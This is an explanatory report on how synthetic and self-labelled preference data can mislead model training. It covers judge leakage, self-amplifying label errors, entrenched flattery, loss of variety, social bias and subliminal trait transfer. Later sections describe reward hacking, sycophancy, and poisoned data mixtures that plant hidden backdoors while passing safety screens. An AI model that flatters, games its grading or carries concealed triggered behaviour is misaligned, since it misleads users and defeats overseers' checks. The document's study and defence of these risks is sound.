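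Training a model to imitate synthetic answers carries more risk of leakage than DPO. When Li and colleagues mixed synthetic answers with human-written ones, leakage rose in proportion to the synthetic share, and they found no safe threshold. Reported label savings deserve particular suspicion when the method also imitates answers from the judge's own model family.

The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their students' answers, so they were not favouring those students by recognizing them. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart did so with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers did carry traces of their source. Rewriting the answers to neutralize their style cut one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing the formatting cut it to 9.8%.

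In the test against human labels, however, paraphrasing the answers didn't help. The best remedy in that test was to adjust the judge's scores using a separate set of examples, which reduced the excess of favourable errors from 17.8 points to 7.3. A simpler precaution is to grade with a model from a different family, or preferably several.

### How a model repeats its own labelling mistake

In self-labelling, the labeller changes along with the model, so a mistake in one round affects the labels in the next. For example, people might prefer the shorter answer 60% of the time when two answers differ only in length, but a small seed set could by chance leave the model leaning slightly towards the longer one. If the gap in implicit reward is 0.05, the model gives the longer answer a 51% chance of winning.

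Self-labelling marks the long answer as the winner every time. Suppose one round of training raises the gap by 1 minus the model's current probability that the long answer wins. The first round then raises the gap by 0.49, to 0.54, and the probability that the long answer wins rises to 63%. The second row shows the same model trained instead on new human labels, 40% of which favour the long answer.

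| Labels used in each round | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 51% | 63% | 71% | 77% |
| New human labels | 51% | 48% | 46% | 45% |

The model grew more confident without new evidence. If each long answer had received a soft label of 51%, the probability the model already assigned to that answer being the better one, training would have changed nothing.

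Two sampled answers are often about equally good, but a hard label makes the model distinguish between them anyway. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue that these forced choices are why self-rewarding training can stall after a few rounds in models of about 7 billion parameters. To soften the labels, they have the previous round's model rank the same answers. If the two rankings agree 80% of the time, the loss gives a weight of 0.8 to the labelled order and 0.2 to the reverse. They report more consistent rewards and better benchmark results. SPA also softens labels, but only for the least confident tenth of pairs.

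Wang and colleagues' method should work well for mistakes that change from round to round. It offers little protection in the example above, where successive models all favour the long answer and so agree completely. They also prove that alternating between labelling and training converges under certain conditions. But the quantity that falls at each step measures how well the model fits labels the model itself produced, so the process can converge on the wrong preference.

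A much larger experiment confirms that stable faults are the ones to worry about. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) used seven methods to train 108 models that had been deliberately given a fault to answer consistently. Some methods had a model choose, revise or score its own answers, and others trained it to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt.

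Sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score provably makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and less common if they are less likely to. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are flattering and the method keeps the best of three. If flattering answers always score higher, it keeps one whenever at least one of the three is flattering, which happens 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, of the time. If they always score lower, it keeps one only when all three are flattering, which happens 3% of the time.

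In the experiments, self-training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, and broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training on bad advice. The most effective methods reduced these faults in about three quarters or more of runs. Flattery usually got worse, and only 12% to 42% of runs reduced it, depending on the method. Africa and Mani suggest that training for agreement between samples tends to remove the other faults because they appear in only some samples, whereas a flattering model flatters consistently.

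Fine-tuning on a model's own answers without any selection produced much of the reduction in the less stable faults, while selecting and revising answers contributed to the growth in flattery. None of the seven methods trained with DPO on self-labelled pairs, so the claim that SPA would entrench flattery in the same way is an inference.

### Lost variety and growing bias over rounds

Repeated self-training also narrows what a model writes. *DIVE* (2025) compared ordinary iterative self-improvement with a version designed to keep answers varied. The ordinary version produced less varied answers on all six measures, and the gap grew with each round.

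A rising average score can hide a decline on harder problems. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) trained models repeatedly on school-level word problems and tested them on harder algebra. Repeated fine-tuning on demonstrations made the algebra results worse. Repeated DPO improved them overall, but the gain came from easier problems, and performance on harder ones declined. The paper recommends tracking results by difficulty.

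Social bias can grow early when a model is trained repeatedly on its own text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written professional biographies, then for five rounds on biographies the model wrote itself. Each synthetic biography began with the first 30 tokens of a real one. The table gives the model's perplexity (how poorly it predicts text), its MMLU knowledge test score, an index of how unequally it recognizes men's and women's professions, and a broader social bias score. Higher numbers on the last two mean more bias.

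| Latest training data | Perplexity | MMLU | Gender gap | Social bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | 16.07 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 0.51 |
| Synthetic, round 1 | 13.60 | 42.0 | 15.8 | 0.65 |
| Synthetic, round 3 | 12.07 | 35.5 | 15.9 | 0.83 |
| Synthetic, round 5 | 10.55 | 32.1 | 19.4 | 1.02 |

After one round, both bias measures had risen while MMLU had barely changed, which supports the claim that bias appears before an obvious loss of ability. By the third round, MMLU had fallen noticeably. Perplexity kept improving, but it was measured on each round's own training text, so the improvement may mean only that the text had become more predictable.

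The pattern was less regular when the model wrote whole biographies after reading three real examples. The gender gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the MMLU score had dropped to 24.6, about chance level, so the smaller gap is not much of an improvement. The experiment used a very small model and plain text rather than preference pairs. It shows that such bias can build up unnoticed, but its numbers don't carry over to DPO.

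Human data can limit the drift. Suppose a model starts with equal numbers of short and long answers, and the filter that selects its next training set is 1.5 times as likely to keep a long one. The odds of a long answer grow by half each round, so the share of long answers rises from 50% to 88% over five rounds and continues towards 100%. If human answers, half of them long, make up a quarter of every training set, the share reaches 70% after five rounds and levels off at 72%.

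The outcome depends heavily on the share of human data. A thousand human answers mixed with 49,000 synthetic ones make up 2% of the data, and in this example the share of long answers would still climb to 97%. To raise the human share to a quarter, the developer would have to repeat each human answer about 16 times, which risks overfitting to them. These calculations are illustrative, but they agree with earlier research that Proskurina and colleagues cite, in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced collapse.

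*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) shows in theory that selecting synthetic data by a single preference can gradually leave a model unable to produce anything but what that preference favors, while selecting by several different preferences can keep the output varied. This is a reason for a small project to keep annotators' conflicting labels instead of reducing them to a majority view before generating more data.

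### Traits that reading the data does not reveal

Reading a sample of synthetic pairs can reveal long answers, flattery and stereotypes, but other traits leave no visible sign in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pass on a trait through text that has no apparent connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A teacher model told to love cats continues lists of random numbers, a filter removes everything except numbers, and a student model is trained on the filtered lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names cats more often than it did before training.

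The effect was strongest when teacher and student shared a base model. One likely reason is that copies of a model link unrelated things in the same way. If a preference for cats makes the teacher slightly more likely to write certain numbers, training a copy to write those numbers may also increase its preference for cats. A model with different weights links things differently, so the same numbers needn't have that effect.

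Nief and colleagues argue that the channel is fragile. They studied LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. The effect grew and then shrank as they added more weights, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on using the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) in training and testing. In one case, 50.4% of the student's answers named wolves with the matching prompt and 12.9% with no prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. These results make accidental transfer less likely, though many small projects do fine-tune with LoRA and a fixed system prompt.

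In preference training, the student can write all the text itself and receive only labels from the judge. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one bit per pair is enough to pass on the judge's own preferences. A neutral Qwen 2.5 7B model wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of it, told to love a particular animal, labeled pairs of them. The researchers trained one student with DPO on these labels and another on the same labels reversed. The two students' preference for the animal then differed by about 13 points for cats and for lions, but by only 1.4 for pandas.

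The abstract's claim that the effect strengthens over repeated rounds holds for fine-tuning on the preferred lists, where the differences were small to begin with, but not for DPO. A second round of DPO weakened the effect for all three animals, from 13.3 to 8.2 points for cats. The labels came from the judge's internal probabilities. When the researchers instead used an ordinary prompt that asked which list the judge preferred, the neutral model with an animal-loving prompt failed to pass on its preference in the expected direction. The usual kind of LLM judge therefore seems to pass on preferences much more weakly than the headline result suggests.

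Scores can also carry a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write made-up words or numbers and learn from a judge's score for each attempt. When the judge favored a particular animal, they found clear evidence of transfer in 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of text and animal. The effects were small and often didn't change which animal the student named. When the judge instead favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the student's answers sometimes showed that trait.

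Kim and Choi also tested whether a shared base model matters. Judges from another model family still rated attempts differently depending on which animal they preferred, and their scores still changed the student. But they favoured different attempts, and the animal preference did not detectably transfer. Choosing a judge from another family therefore seems to help against hidden traits as well as preference leakage.

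*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) discusses a hidden influence that works through the selection of ordinary preference pairs. The selected pairs look unrelated to the trait, yet DPO on them can produce it, even in a student from a different model family. The paper also presents SALVE, a tool that searches for a written prompt that captures what a dataset would teach. On these pairs, SALVE recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait, and a control with randomly chosen pairs helped confirm that the signal came from the selection. An auditor could use such a tool to get a readable prompt to check before training.

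Checking a dataset by itself can also miss harm that appears only after it is mixed with other data. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding contrasting clean data to harmful data that has little effect alone can create a hidden backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. In one experiment, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers under those conditions from about 7% to 16%, while ordinary tests showed no change. The researchers built these datasets deliberately and used small models, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it does. A developer should therefore audit the final mixture and the model trained on it, even if each part passed its own check. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic,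 also showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Filters still have some value. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) gave a language model predictions of what a dataset would teach, to help it find and remove the rows responsible. On a public set of conversations that had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter, training on the data filtered this way added the least misalignment for all four models tested, though for one of them a filter without the predictions did equally well. When the researchers planted flattery in a tenth of a dataset, removing a random half of the data did not help.

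Replacing data may work better than removing it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted behaviours that a version of Google's Gemini had picked up from supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher model write the answers removed the behaviour, but dropping the same prompts from the training data did not. They don't know which features of the remaining data carry such behaviours. For synthetic preferences, the equivalent would be to have another model write or label the suspect pairs, though they did not test that.

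### Which faults a tiny seed set makes worse

None of these experiments varied the number of human preference labels while measuring a fault. What follows is therefore mostly inference.

The clearest case is a preference that appears in the seed labels by chance. Suppose a seed set has 100 pairs, and in 20 of them exactly one answer uses a list. Even if people don't care about lists, there is a 12% chance that the labels will split 14 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction. If the same holds independently for five features, the chance that at least one split is that uneven is 46%. With 1,000 pairs, and 200 that differ in each feature, a split of 70% or more would almost never arise by chance. A self-labelling method that starts from 100 pairs may therefore amplify a preference that people don't have.

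A larger seed set doesn't remove a bias that annotators really share, such as the preference for lists in the Skywork data, and only gives a more precise estimate of it. The 2.6-point spread between SPA's three seed sets of 2,000 labels is consistent with chance differences in sampling affecting results, but it doesn't show which features were responsible.

Drift over rounds is probably worse too, because a tiny seed set is a small part of the final data and can do little to correct the drift. For preference leakage, the researchers measured the effect of the synthetic share with the total fixed at 30,000 examples. It is an inference that the same holds when the total grows and the human part stays at a few hundred labels.

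Hidden traits are different because they come from the model that writes, labels or selects the synthetic data. There is little reason to think that 1,000 seed labels would block them better than 100, unless some of the labels happened to concern the trait. The number of seed labels should matter less than where the judge comes from and whether anyone tests the trained model for unexpected behaviour.

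A tiny seed set also makes every fault harder to detect. If a judge agrees with 70 of 100 held-out labels, the 95% margin of error is about nine points either way, so a fault that lowers accuracy by five points could easily go unnoticed. A targeted test shows more for the same effort. Testing a judge on padded and unpadded versions of 100 answers would quickly reveal if it picks the padded version 80% of the time when people are evenly split. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid annotators $1 per judgement, so three judgements on each of 100 pairs cost $300 per feature. A thousand crowdworker comparisons in AlpacaFarm cost the same, so a small project may be able to afford the test for only one or two features, and length is the sensible one to start with.
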